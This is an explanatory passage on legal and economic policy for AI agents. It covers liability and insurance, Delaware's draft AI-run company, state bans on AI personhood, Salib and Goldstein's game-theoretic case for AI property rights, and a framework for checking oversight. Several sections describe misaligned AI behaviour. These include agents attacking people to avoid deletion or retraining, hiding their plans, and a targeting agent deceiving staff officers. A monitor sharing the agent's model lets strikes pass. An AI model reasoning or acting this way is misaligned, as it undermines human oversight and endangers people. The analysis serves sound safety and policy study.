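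The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for business, and the loss of private data. If the chemical plant exploded, injured neighbours could claim under it, but the owner of the warehouse next door could not claim for the building. Investors who lost money when a trading agent crashed the market could not claim either, and neither could customers who paid an AI cartel's prices. Those victims depend mainly on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier for victims of AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

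The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. State courts apply negligence and product liability law but have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a family bring product liability claims over a chatbot app. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would settle the question for chatbots by classifying them as consumer products. According to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), providers would be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill went to a committee in October 2026 and was still there in mid-November. Its duty covers users, not third parties such as the neighbours of a chemical plant run by an AI agent.

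Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Suppliers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent.

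Blycha and colleagues add that an agent's unpredictability is a weak defence under negligence law. Courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Since agents are publicly known to have exceeded their instructions, a company that deploys one ought to expect that it may do the same.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Blycha and colleagues report that the suit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. If the case reaches judgment, it could help define what counts as reasonable care by an AI developer.

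### When the firm cannot pay

All these rules assume that the firm can pay the damages it owes. A firm is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the firm that runs the chemical plant is worth only $2 million. It can lose no more than that, however large the damages award. The table compares how much this firm and a firm that could pay in full would each save in expected liability by taking care.

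| Rule | Firm that can pay in full | Firm with $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Strict liability with doubled damages | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The care costs $200,000, so under every rule the first firm takes it and the second skips it. Doubling the damages has no effect on a firm that cannot pay the original sum. Better identification of agents also does little. If it raised the share of harms that lead to payment from 50% to 80%, strict liability would make care worth $800,000 to the first firm but only $16,000 to the second.

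Under strict liability, the firm would need at least $40 million in assets for care to pay for itself, since 1% × 50% × $40 million is $200,000. Few start-ups have that much, though an AI agent can let a very small company act on a large scale.

Rich companies can also deliberately make themselves judgment-proof by putting each dangerous activity into a separate company with few assets. A New York taxi owner in the 1960s divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court refused to make him personally liable merely because the company that owned it had so few assets. A developer could divide its AI agents among companies in the same way.

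### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem if the insurer covers the whole loss and can see whether the firm takes care. The insurer expects to pay out $1 million for a careless firm and $500,000 for a careful one. If it sets its premiums accordingly, the firm saves $500,000 in premiums by spending $200,000 on precautions, so it takes them. Victims who receive payment also recover their full loss.

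The law would have to require this insurance, because a judgment-proof firm would not otherwise buy it. A firm with $2 million would have to spend $700,000 on care and insurance to avoid an expected loss of only $20,000. If it stayed uninsured, its potential victims would bear the losses it could not pay.

If the insurer cannot monitor care, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. Care then saves the firm nothing, compared with $10,000 without insurance. The firm therefore skips the care, and the insurer expects this and charges at least $1 million. Insurance then pays victims but doesn't make them safer, because the accident remains twice as likely as it should be. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss to the firm, but here the firm's share would have to be $40 million, which it doesn't have.

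An insurer could test an AI agent, read its logs and limit what it may do. Tests are less reliable if a misaligned agent can recognise them, so it would do better to require limits that the insurer can check, such as a physical valve that the agent cannot open.

Insurers also face the risk, mostly absent from car insurance, that one flaw will cause many accidents at once. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $100 million accident, the accidents are independent, and half lead to payment, an insurer can expect to pay about $500 million. If all the firms use the same model and one flaw causes an accident at every firm, the claims could reach $100 billion. Some insurers already want to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm from generative AI.

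A *bond* is money that someone sets aside in advance and loses if an accident happens. A $100 million bond exposes the firm to the whole loss, so taking care again saves it $500,000. A $40 million bond would be just enough to make taking care worthwhile. The firm would have to persuade investors to put up the money, and investors with $40 million at stake would want to supervise the agent themselves.

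But bonds are expensive. If tying up $40 million forgoes 3% a year in returns, the bond costs $1.2 million a year. That is more than the $1 million of harm the care prevents, if the example's figures are also annual. Insurance with good monitoring is much cheaper because the insurer can use the same reserves to cover many firms. A bond makes more sense where no insurer can observe care, and where the possible harm is so large that society may not mind if small firms stay out of the market.

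In the American nuclear industry, each reactor's operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a pool worth about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could form a similar pool, though AI agents are much harder to count than reactors.

### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI agents

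Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, may give AI agents a legal form of their own. In July 2025, the governor signed a resolution directing state officials to design a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial with relaxed rules. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

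An AI agent would manage the AIC, which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each AIC would have one owner, called its member, and during the trial that member would have to be a Delaware business. One AIC could not own another, so agents could not build chains of companies with no person behind them. A committee that includes the secretary of state and the attorney general would admit each applicant. A test could last up to 24 months, and the whole trial could last up to 30 months.

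Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who owns it, that it has a liability shield, and that the state does not endorse it. The draft would let it test its services only on businesses and other organisations, not individuals. Its agent would have to record every action, and the owner would have to be able to shut the agent down. The secretary of state could suspend a test or order the company dissolved.

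Many legal claims require proof that the defendant knew or intended something. This makes AI agents hard to sue, because a company could argue that its software did neither. Under the draft, courts would presume that the agent and the AIC knew every fact the agent held or could derive. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

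Under the most disputed provision, the AIC's debts would be its own, and the owner would not be liable for its acts if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. To qualify, the AIC would need enough capital for its business, assets that exceed its liabilities by a minimum sum set by the secretary of state, and at least that sum in cash or similar assets. Owners would lose this protection if they used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it act outside its stated purpose when they knew or should have known. They would also remain liable for their own conduct, which could include carelessness in setting up the agent.

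By the chemical plant calculation, the owner of a business that could cause $100 million of harm would have no financial reason to spend $200,000 on safety if the secretary set that minimum at $2 million, but would have one if it were $40 million. The draft permits the AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

The draft may also contradict itself on this point. It requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC lacks adequate capital, and lets creditors enforce that duty, but it also makes the AIC solely responsible for its own debts. A $100 million judgment would leave almost any AIC without adequate capital, so the duty, read literally, could make the owner pay the judgment. Legislators should specify which rule prevails rather than leave the question to a court.

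Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, support the plan, arguing that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives victims a definite target to sue. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They also expect autonomous businesses to appear whatever the law says, and warn that a ban would drive them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. In 2023 Nay argued in the journal *Science* that existing laws in several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company.

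This last argument has some force, because an AIC is more accountable than an ordinary limited liability company run by an agent. The ordinary company also shields its owner from liability, but generally without any minimum capital, log of the agent's decisions, or warning to customers. But the sandbox is voluntary, so owners who want to avoid its duties can keep using ordinary companies.

Critics focus on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting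 state AI initiatives.

Delaware has a financial interest too, since corporate taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the public case for the plan came from the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm building it. Outsiders would struggle to check how the trial was going, because the draft exempts the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the draft bill as of 19 November. Legislators will probably take it up in 2027.

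### Laws that deny AI personhood

Other states are moving the opposite way. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and in June The Regulatory Review listed bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending. Ohio's bill went to committee in October 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025), and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. Tennessee's bill became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person".

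The sponsors' most practical reason is liability. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and a Kentucky legislator proposed a bill in September to stop anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Their worry makes sense, because if an agent were a person with no money, its owner could blame it for everything and victims would get nothing.

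Some sponsors have broader aims. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI systems that companies have appointed as chief executives and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office. Missouri's bill would also prevent an AI system from being anyone's spouse. Ohio's sponsor justified the bill by saying that only humans bear God's image. Washington's ban on AI personhood is part of a bill responding to a city's decision to give a river legal rights.

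In his Regulatory Review essay, Tony Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that the laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering the question. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years. He suggests that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. While in force, they would still stop companies from blaming their software.

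Consciousness matters less to liability than this debate suggests. Corporations are legal persons even though nobody thinks they have feelings. A legislature could declare all AI systems non-sentient and still let one manage a company, or give AI agents some rights for practical reasons, such as reducing their motive to fight people.

Delaware's plan therefore does not clearly conflict with the other states' laws. The AIC would be the legal person, and the AI agent would be its manager. However, the draft counts the agent as a "person" in provisions that refer to the manager, which could give an opponent in Tennessee grounds to object. States normally recognise companies formed elsewhere, and no court has decided whether a ban on AI personhood would change that for an AIC.

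A ban on AI personhood keeps the owner from blaming the agent, but it doesn't ensure that the owner can pay damages. Someone injured in Tennessee by an ordinary company with $2 million could collect no more than someone injured in Delaware by an AIC with $2 million. For both to be paid in full, the law would have to require the company to carry enough insurance or capital before it switched the agent on.

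## Giving AI systems property and contract rights as a safeguard

An AI agent that ran one of Delaware's proposed companies would own nothing itself, because a person would own the company. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further, arguing that capable AI systems should be able to hold property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. They propose these rights to protect people rather than AI systems, because they think an agent that can get what it wants by trading has less reason to fight for it.

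### Why current law could lead to conflict

Salib and Goldstein think an AI system threatens humanity when its goals conflict with people's, it reasons strategically, and it has moderate power. Moderate power means the system has some chance of defeating human control but would risk a great deal by trying. People can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one could overpower them regardless of the law. Salib and Goldstein consider the systems of early 2026 weak but expect moderately powerful ones soon.

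Under current law an AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may copy, retrain or delete it. A company has good reason to replace an agent that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. An agent that foresees this has reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goal after deletion. The police and the courts would side with the owner, so an agent that harmed only one executive would face a much larger response. It therefore does better to disable everyone who might intervene. People who expect such an attack have reason to attack first.

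Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between AI systems and people. Each player can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AI systems' payoff, and the second is people's.

| Default game | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

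These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Mutual attack is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Repeating the game cannot help, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate.

The payoffs assume that attackers have the advantage and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model therefore explains how a war could start between players who would both prefer peace, but it is not evidence that such a war is likely.

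### Why threats and a right not to be harmed fail

Threatening to punish the agent does little to deter it in this game. It already expects people to delete it, so threatening to delete it for breaking into a bank adds nothing. Similarly, if robbery carried the death penalty, a robber would face no extra punishment for killing the witnesses.

People could instead promise not to delete or retrain an AI agent needlessly. But its owner could still make it work almost entirely for the owner's benefit, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it, and the agent could only obey or attack.

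| Game with a right not to be harmed | People exploit | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

With these payoffs, the promise prevents an attack. An exploited agent gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, and people get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. But peace depends on people continuing to exploit the agent. If they left it alone, it would be tempted to attack for a payoff of 5,000.

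It is also fragile. The agent needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so the two must have more than 4,000 to share. Suppose fighting causes greater losses, so an unopposed attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. The default game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but people and the agent now have only 3,999 to share, and no division gives both enough to keep the peace.

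The promise is also hard to believe. Everything it gives the agent comes out of people's share, so people will always be tempted to break it, and an agent that expects them to will attack. If people think the agent is growing stronger, they also have reason to fight while they can still win.

### How repeated trade changes the best strategy

The agent and its developer cannot solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But they can make small, ordinary bargains. A company might give an agent 1,000 hours of computing power to use on the agent's own projects in return for the design of a vaccine. If either fails to deliver, a court can order it to pay. Both sides gain because each values what it receives more than what it gives up.

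Contracts are of little use to an AI agent unless it can also own property and sue over harm. Otherwise, its developer could take whatever it earned, and people could get its work by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned merchants and seized their wealth. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover their loans from a debtor in prison.

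Salib and Goldstein would not let AI agents copy or improve themselves freely, or keep their activities private, because an agent could use these freedoms to become much stronger or to hide its strength. They take no firm position on political rights, noting that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts even though they cannot vote.

In the new game, each completed trade brings both sides 3 and lets them trade again. An attack ends the game.

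| Trading game | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | 3 / 3 in every round |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it would have gained from a successful surprise attack. If both expect to trade at least that long, neither gains by attacking a partner who trades, so peaceful trade becomes an equilibrium.

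Mutual attack remains an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Suppose the agent believes that people will keep trading with probability p, and that lasting trade is worth V. Trading is then worth pV and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1−p), so trading is the better choice if

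p ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If trade is worth 5,001 to the agent, the agent has to be 99.9% sure that people will not attack. At 6,000, it needs to be only 50% sure, and at 10,000, about 17%. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would itself reassure an agent, since people who planned to attack would have little reason to grant them. By this formula, reassurance matters most when trade is worth only slightly more than an attack.

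### Whether the agent values future trade

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the agent is patient enough. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if

δ > 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994.

Below that threshold, no number of rounds is enough. At 0.99, for example, endless trade is worth only 300. How demanding the threshold is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, the agent has to value next year about 80% as much as this one, which is a modest requirement. If they trade once a year, it has to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Larger trades also help. If each were worth 300, the threshold would fall to 0.94.

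Even a patient agent may gain more from attacking than from trading if it expects trade to stop soon. An agent that trades daily and expects its developer to retire it in a year can earn only 1,095 from trade, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. Property rights would therefore do little for peace unless the agent could expect to go on existing or could leave its money to someone who would pursue its goal.

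Salib and Goldstein cite human history as evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. People also have reasons for avoiding war, such as grief and fear, that an AI system may lack.

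### What people could still sell

Trade cannot keep the peace if people have nothing the agent wants. Someone has an *absolute advantage* in a task if they can do it with fewer resources than others, and a *comparative advantage* if they give up less other work to do it. Suppose an agent can use an hour of chip time either to test 100 possible drugs or to steer a robot that repairs 10 servers, while a human technician can test one drug or repair one server in an hour.

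| | Drugs tested per hour | Servers repaired per hour | Tests given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Technician | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has the absolute advantage in both testing and repairs. But it gives up 10 tests for each repair it makes, while the technician gives up only one, so the technician has the comparative advantage in repairs. If the technician makes the repairs and the agent gives it the results of four tests for each one, the agent gains six tests per repair and the technician gains three.

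Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even to an agent that is far better at everything, but only if the agent is short of something people do not need. An agent short of AI chips gains by hiring people, because people can live without chips. But people need energy, so an agent short of electricity might do better to take over the power stations and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark".

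Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. In the example, the agent can repair a server itself with a tenth of a chip-hour, so it will not pay the technician more than that computing time is worth. If a chip-hour rents for $2, the technician earns at most 20 cents an hour. A chip-hour would have to be worth $500 for the maximum to reach $50. Good wages would therefore require chips to stay very scarce relative to the valuable work they could do, but the supply of computing power is growing fast.

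If the technician saves the agent only 20 cents an hour, the agent loses very little by doing without the technician, so it has little incentive to keep the peace. People could also sell land, minerals and power stations, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this gives the agent a reason to keep the peace only until it has bought them. They accept that human work may eventually lose its value to AI systems, and that property and contract rights would then no longer protect anyone.

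### Courts and the cost of fighting

In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), podcast host Daniel Filan questioned whether agents need courts, since buyers mostly rely on a seller's reputation and suing over a small purchase costs more than it is worth. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that much of its effect depends on the law. At present, a developer could legally empty its own model's digital wallet. Salib doubted that complex economies could work without courts, and asked what would happen to Apple if anyone with its passwords could take its money.

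A court can order a data centre to supply the computing time it has sold to an AI agent. If the agent breaks a contract, the court can freeze its bank account, unless the agent has moved its money to a country that ignores the order. No higher court can stop a legislature from repealing the agent's rights or taxing away its savings. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments seldom tax foreign companies into ruin, because they would lose the benefits of trade. But a government in a debt crisis might prefer a rich agent's savings to many years of future trade.

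Filan also pointed out that a side that knows it can win is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib agreed. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and an AI agent destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peace that gives them more. If the agent's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from a war, and people can keep at most 28% in a peaceful deal. If the agent were sure to win and the war destroyed nothing, it would accept only a deal that gave it all the resources.

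People can make sure that AI systems would lose a lot by fighting, even if a human victory isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein suggest a worldwide shutdown system that need only work some of the time, and an automatic device that would cripple advanced chip production if AI systems seized power. The shutdown system seems worth having whether or not AI systems get rights. The device would itself be dangerous, since a false alarm or a terrorist could set it off.

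### Whether rights would make AI systems more dangerous

An AI agent with a bank account could buy chips, weapons or political influence. It might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously but think rights would still reduce the overall risk. In their model, a moderately powerful agent without rights attacks almost at once, so at worst, rights would replace an early war with a later, more destructive one.

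That reply depends heavily on the assumption that the early war is nearly certain. Suppose people would lose an early war half the time, and would always lose a later one against an agent that had grown rich. If the early war is certain, granting rights makes people safer as long as the chance of a later war is below 50%. But if only one such agent in five would ever have attacked, that chance has to be below 10%.

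Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights. They would forbid an agent to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and would require it to keep records of how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the agent gain power, not on the harm done so far. Because the agent would have property to lose, courts could fine it for small breaches, and they could bar it from trading for large ones. These penalties would deter an agent only if it expected to be caught, and a secret effort to train a better version of itself could be as hard to find as a hidden weapons programme.

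Matthew Barnett (2024), who supports the proposal in a forum post also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, raises further enforcement problems. If one agent easily creates another that commits a crime, a court has to decide whether to hold both responsible. It also has to find suitable penalties, since prison may not be the best punishment for software.

### Whether people could still switch an agent off

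Another worry is that an agent with rights could go to court to stop anyone from switching it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances rights against safety and would not prevent a shutdown. For example, American officials can destroy contaminated food at once and give its owner a hearing afterwards. The paper adds that advanced AI systems may cooperate less with people who treat them as objects to delete at will.

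Much depends on who may use the off switch and when. The agent is back in the default game if a developer can use the switch whenever a better model comes along. It has a reason to avoid serious breaches if an official can use the switch only after finding evidence of one. But an official who waits for clear evidence may act too late against an agent that hides its plans.

Some proposals leave people with less control. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. This would remove the fear of deletion that drives the default game, but it would also prevent courts from ordering deletion, the most serious penalty they could impose. One objection is that a superintelligent system might accept such a bargain only at first. The paper answers that AI systems would also want the law to protect them from one another.

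### The cost to people, and the timing

Giving AI systems property and contract rights would reduce their current owners' income. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein argue that faster growth would more than make up for this, because agents that keep what they earn would work harder and invent more. They cite an estimate that ending serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. Developers could receive a share of their agents' earnings, and governments could tax and redistribute the agents' wealth.

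If agents with rights consumed half of all output, and the economy grew by 5% a year instead of 3%, people would be worse off for about 36 years and better off after that. But the comparison with serfs may not hold. A landlord could not change what a serf wanted, but a developer can train an agent to work hard without pay, unless the agent is misaligned and hides how well it could work.

Timing is also difficult. If lawmakers wait until an agent can threaten people, war may come first, but rights granted early may be hard to take back once agents are part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein favor acting early, arguing that rights for weak systems add little danger and that granting them while people could still dominate such systems would convincingly show good faith. But they would wait until an agent can use its rights sensibly, just as the law lets children cancel most contracts.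 The AI shopkeepers that customers talked into discounts probably don't meet that standard.

Salib and Goldstein also expect that people would unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems caused a disaster. This expectation weakens their argument, because AI agents could foresee the withdrawal too. If one agent's crime could lead to all the others losing their property, a peaceful agent would have less incentive to rely on the law. Withdrawing rights only from the guilty agents would preserve that incentive, but courts would first have to decide which copies and successors counted as the same agent.

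Lawmakers could grant these rights gradually. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can assemble differently for different problems. A pilot program might let an agent own up to $10,000 and sue over unpaid bills. Such a low limit would make it harder for the agent to buy power, but would also leave it with little to lose by breaking the law.

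Politicians may never test this policy. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that makes a similar proposal, admits that giving rights to AI systems because they show signs of misalignment looks risky and would probably be very unpopular. Such a policy could also lead an obedient agent to pretend to be rebellious in order to gain property.

### Hanson's case for law over values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that good law would protect people better than shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he reports that most of his students wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop accepted powerful robots but thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups, because people who have to move to another country look for good trade and safety from violence, not a survey of the inhabitants' values. He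 thought people should want much the same from robots.

Hanson expected robots to become vastly more capable than people eventually, and compared living among them to retiring abroad. A retiree has little work to offer but can live comfortably if the neighbours respect property. If people owned only 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would still be ten times as rich as before. Salib and Goldstein's peace depends on human work staying valuable, so it would break down at this stage, but Hanson's would hold if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people.

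However, a legal system can protect most of its members while excluding others. The American slave states enforced contracts between free people and treated the people they enslaved as property. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property and take everyone else's. Hanson's later essay *Seek Peace, Not Values* partly answers this concern by recommending that people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions, so that many natural alliances include both. For example, if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, it would be harder for AI systems to take people's property without damaging their own.

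Hanson also made clear in that essay that robots' values make some difference, but his critics think they matter much more. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that an AI system that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. A reader of Hanson's first essay objected that engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law could also give them other values.

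Salib and Goldstein's model offers that reader an answer, since a misaligned agent might obey the law simply because it profits from trade. But this works only while people have something to sell. Hanson's retired humans would have to rely on AI systems still needing the law to deal with one another, and losing more than they would gain by excluding people from its protection.

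## Judging whether the constraints are enough

A government may have limited an agent's computing power, tested it, reviewed its weapons and made its owner buy insurance, and still not know whether that is enough. It can judge this better by listing the ways the agent or its principal could gain power they should not have, and asking who would stop each one. Counting the safeguards doesn't settle the question, because five of them may guard against the same danger and leave another unaddressed.

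### Five questions for each route to power

An AI agent can gain power by controlling weapons or money directly, by influencing the people who control them, or by becoming so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Judging whether the constraints are enough means answering five questions separately for each route.

1. Who would notice? The answer should be a particular person or office, with information that does not come from the agent.
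2. Who may act? Someone needs the legal power to intervene, and it matters how much they must prove before using it.
3. How fast could they act? The time to notice, the time to decide and the time to carry out the decision should add up to less than the time until the harm becomes permanent.
4. With what means? A right to shut down a data centre is worth little to an office without engineers, or to one that has never practised.
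5. Does the person or office depend on the agent? A regulator whose own work would stop without it, or a board that lives on its profits, has a reason to hesitate.

A route is safe enough only if at least one person or office meets every criterion. If one office would notice the problem and another has to act, the time needed to persuade the second office also counts. Where the harm could be catastrophic, at least two people or offices should meet every criterion, with separate sources of information.

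### A military case

Suppose the headquarters' agent, which must keep a supply road open, is misaligned and aims to destroy as many vehicles as possible. Staff officers approve every strike, but they trust the agent's descriptions, and it can use that trust to gain power. In the third week, it begins to describe farm lorries as fuel trucks.

The officers are unlikely to notice, because they see the road through images that the agent selects. The farmers know at once, but their complaint takes two days to reach the headquarters. By then, at six wrong strikes a day, there have been a dozen. The commander could decide in a minute to stop using the agent, without anyone's permission, but may hesitate. If the headquarters sent half its planners elsewhere when the agent arrived, it may be unable to hold the road without the agent, which gives the commander a strong motive to disbelieve the farmers.

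This headquarters already has enough legal authority, so a law giving the commander more would change nothing. Pictures from a drone the agent doesn't control would help much more. If an officer used them to check a random quarter of targets before they were struck, the officer would have an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) of catching at least one of the first day's six mistakes. On average, three wrong strikes would go ahead before the officer caught one, instead of twelve. Planning without the agent one day a week would keep the staff able to work without it.

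Neither change helps if the commander wants the lorries destroyed. The five questions then apply to the commander, who is constrained only if a higher headquarters, a prosecutor or an ally would notice and could act, which may not be the case in a war of conquest.

### A market case

Suppose the AI-run firm that lawfully doubles its market share every year, starting from 5%, makes car parts. Many people would notice, since its rivals would complain and its customers know what they pay. American authorities could not act, but British or German ones could after an inquiry.

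Speed is the main difficulty. Suppose the inquiry, the order and the appeals take three years, and the authority wants to finish before the firm has 40% of the market. It would have to start when the firm had 5%, and hardly any authority would investigate a firm that small. If it waited until the firm had 20%, the firm would have the whole market in a little over two years. Car makers that had dropped their other suppliers would probably oppose a break-up because they would depend on the firm, although the authority does not.

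A modest measure that takes effect early may therefore work better than a drastic one that comes late. If the firm charges $9 for a part and its rivals charge $10, a car maker that buys a fifth of its parts from the rivals pays $9.20 on average, only about 2% more, and helps keep them in business. But each car maker would rather let the others pay the extra, so the authority might have to make these purchases compulsory. Delay also matters less here than on the supply road, because a customer who overpays for two years loses only money.

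### Why safeguards fail together

Suppose four safeguards stand between an agent and a dangerous act. Each fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent. All four then fail together with a probability of 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of some event that disables all four at once. The chance of total failure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201,

or about 2%, which is 200 times as high. The table shows how much various improvements would help.

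| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | 0.01% |
| The same four with a 2% shared cause | 2.01% |
| The same, after halving each safeguard's own failure rate to 5% | 2.00% |
| The original four with a fifth that has the same weakness | 2.00% |
| The original four with a fifth that does not have it | 0.20% |

When safeguards share a weakness, making each one twice as good barely reduces the chance that they all fail. Adding even a mediocre safeguard without that weakness cuts the chance of total failure to a tenth.

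Engineers have long known about this problem. In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed. Having three engines protected the passengers against a random fault in any one of them, but not against a maintenance mistake repeated on all three.

The most obvious shared cause of failure among AI agents is a common model. If the agent that proposes a strike, the monitor that checks its reasoning and the program that summarises both for the commander all run on the same model, an image that fools one may fool all three. If the model is misaligned, the monitor may share the agent's goal and let the strike pass. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects a similar problem in government. He thinks agents that draft and interpret laws will probably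 run on a few base models, the large models on which companies build their products, because the leading ones are notably better than the rest. An agent that wrote a statute and another that drafted judgments under it could then have the same biases.

Safeguards can also share a database, a cloud provider, a budget or a boss. An executive who wants to release a model before a rival does can overrule the testers, the security staff and the lawyers all at once.

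Hadfield and Koh consider an economy in which AI agents shop for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. In a large market, the mistakes have little effect on prices if they are independent and average out to zero. If the agents all lean towards certain marketplaces, the mistakes add up and prices stop reflecting what people want. This would mislead an authority that watched prices for signs of trouble.

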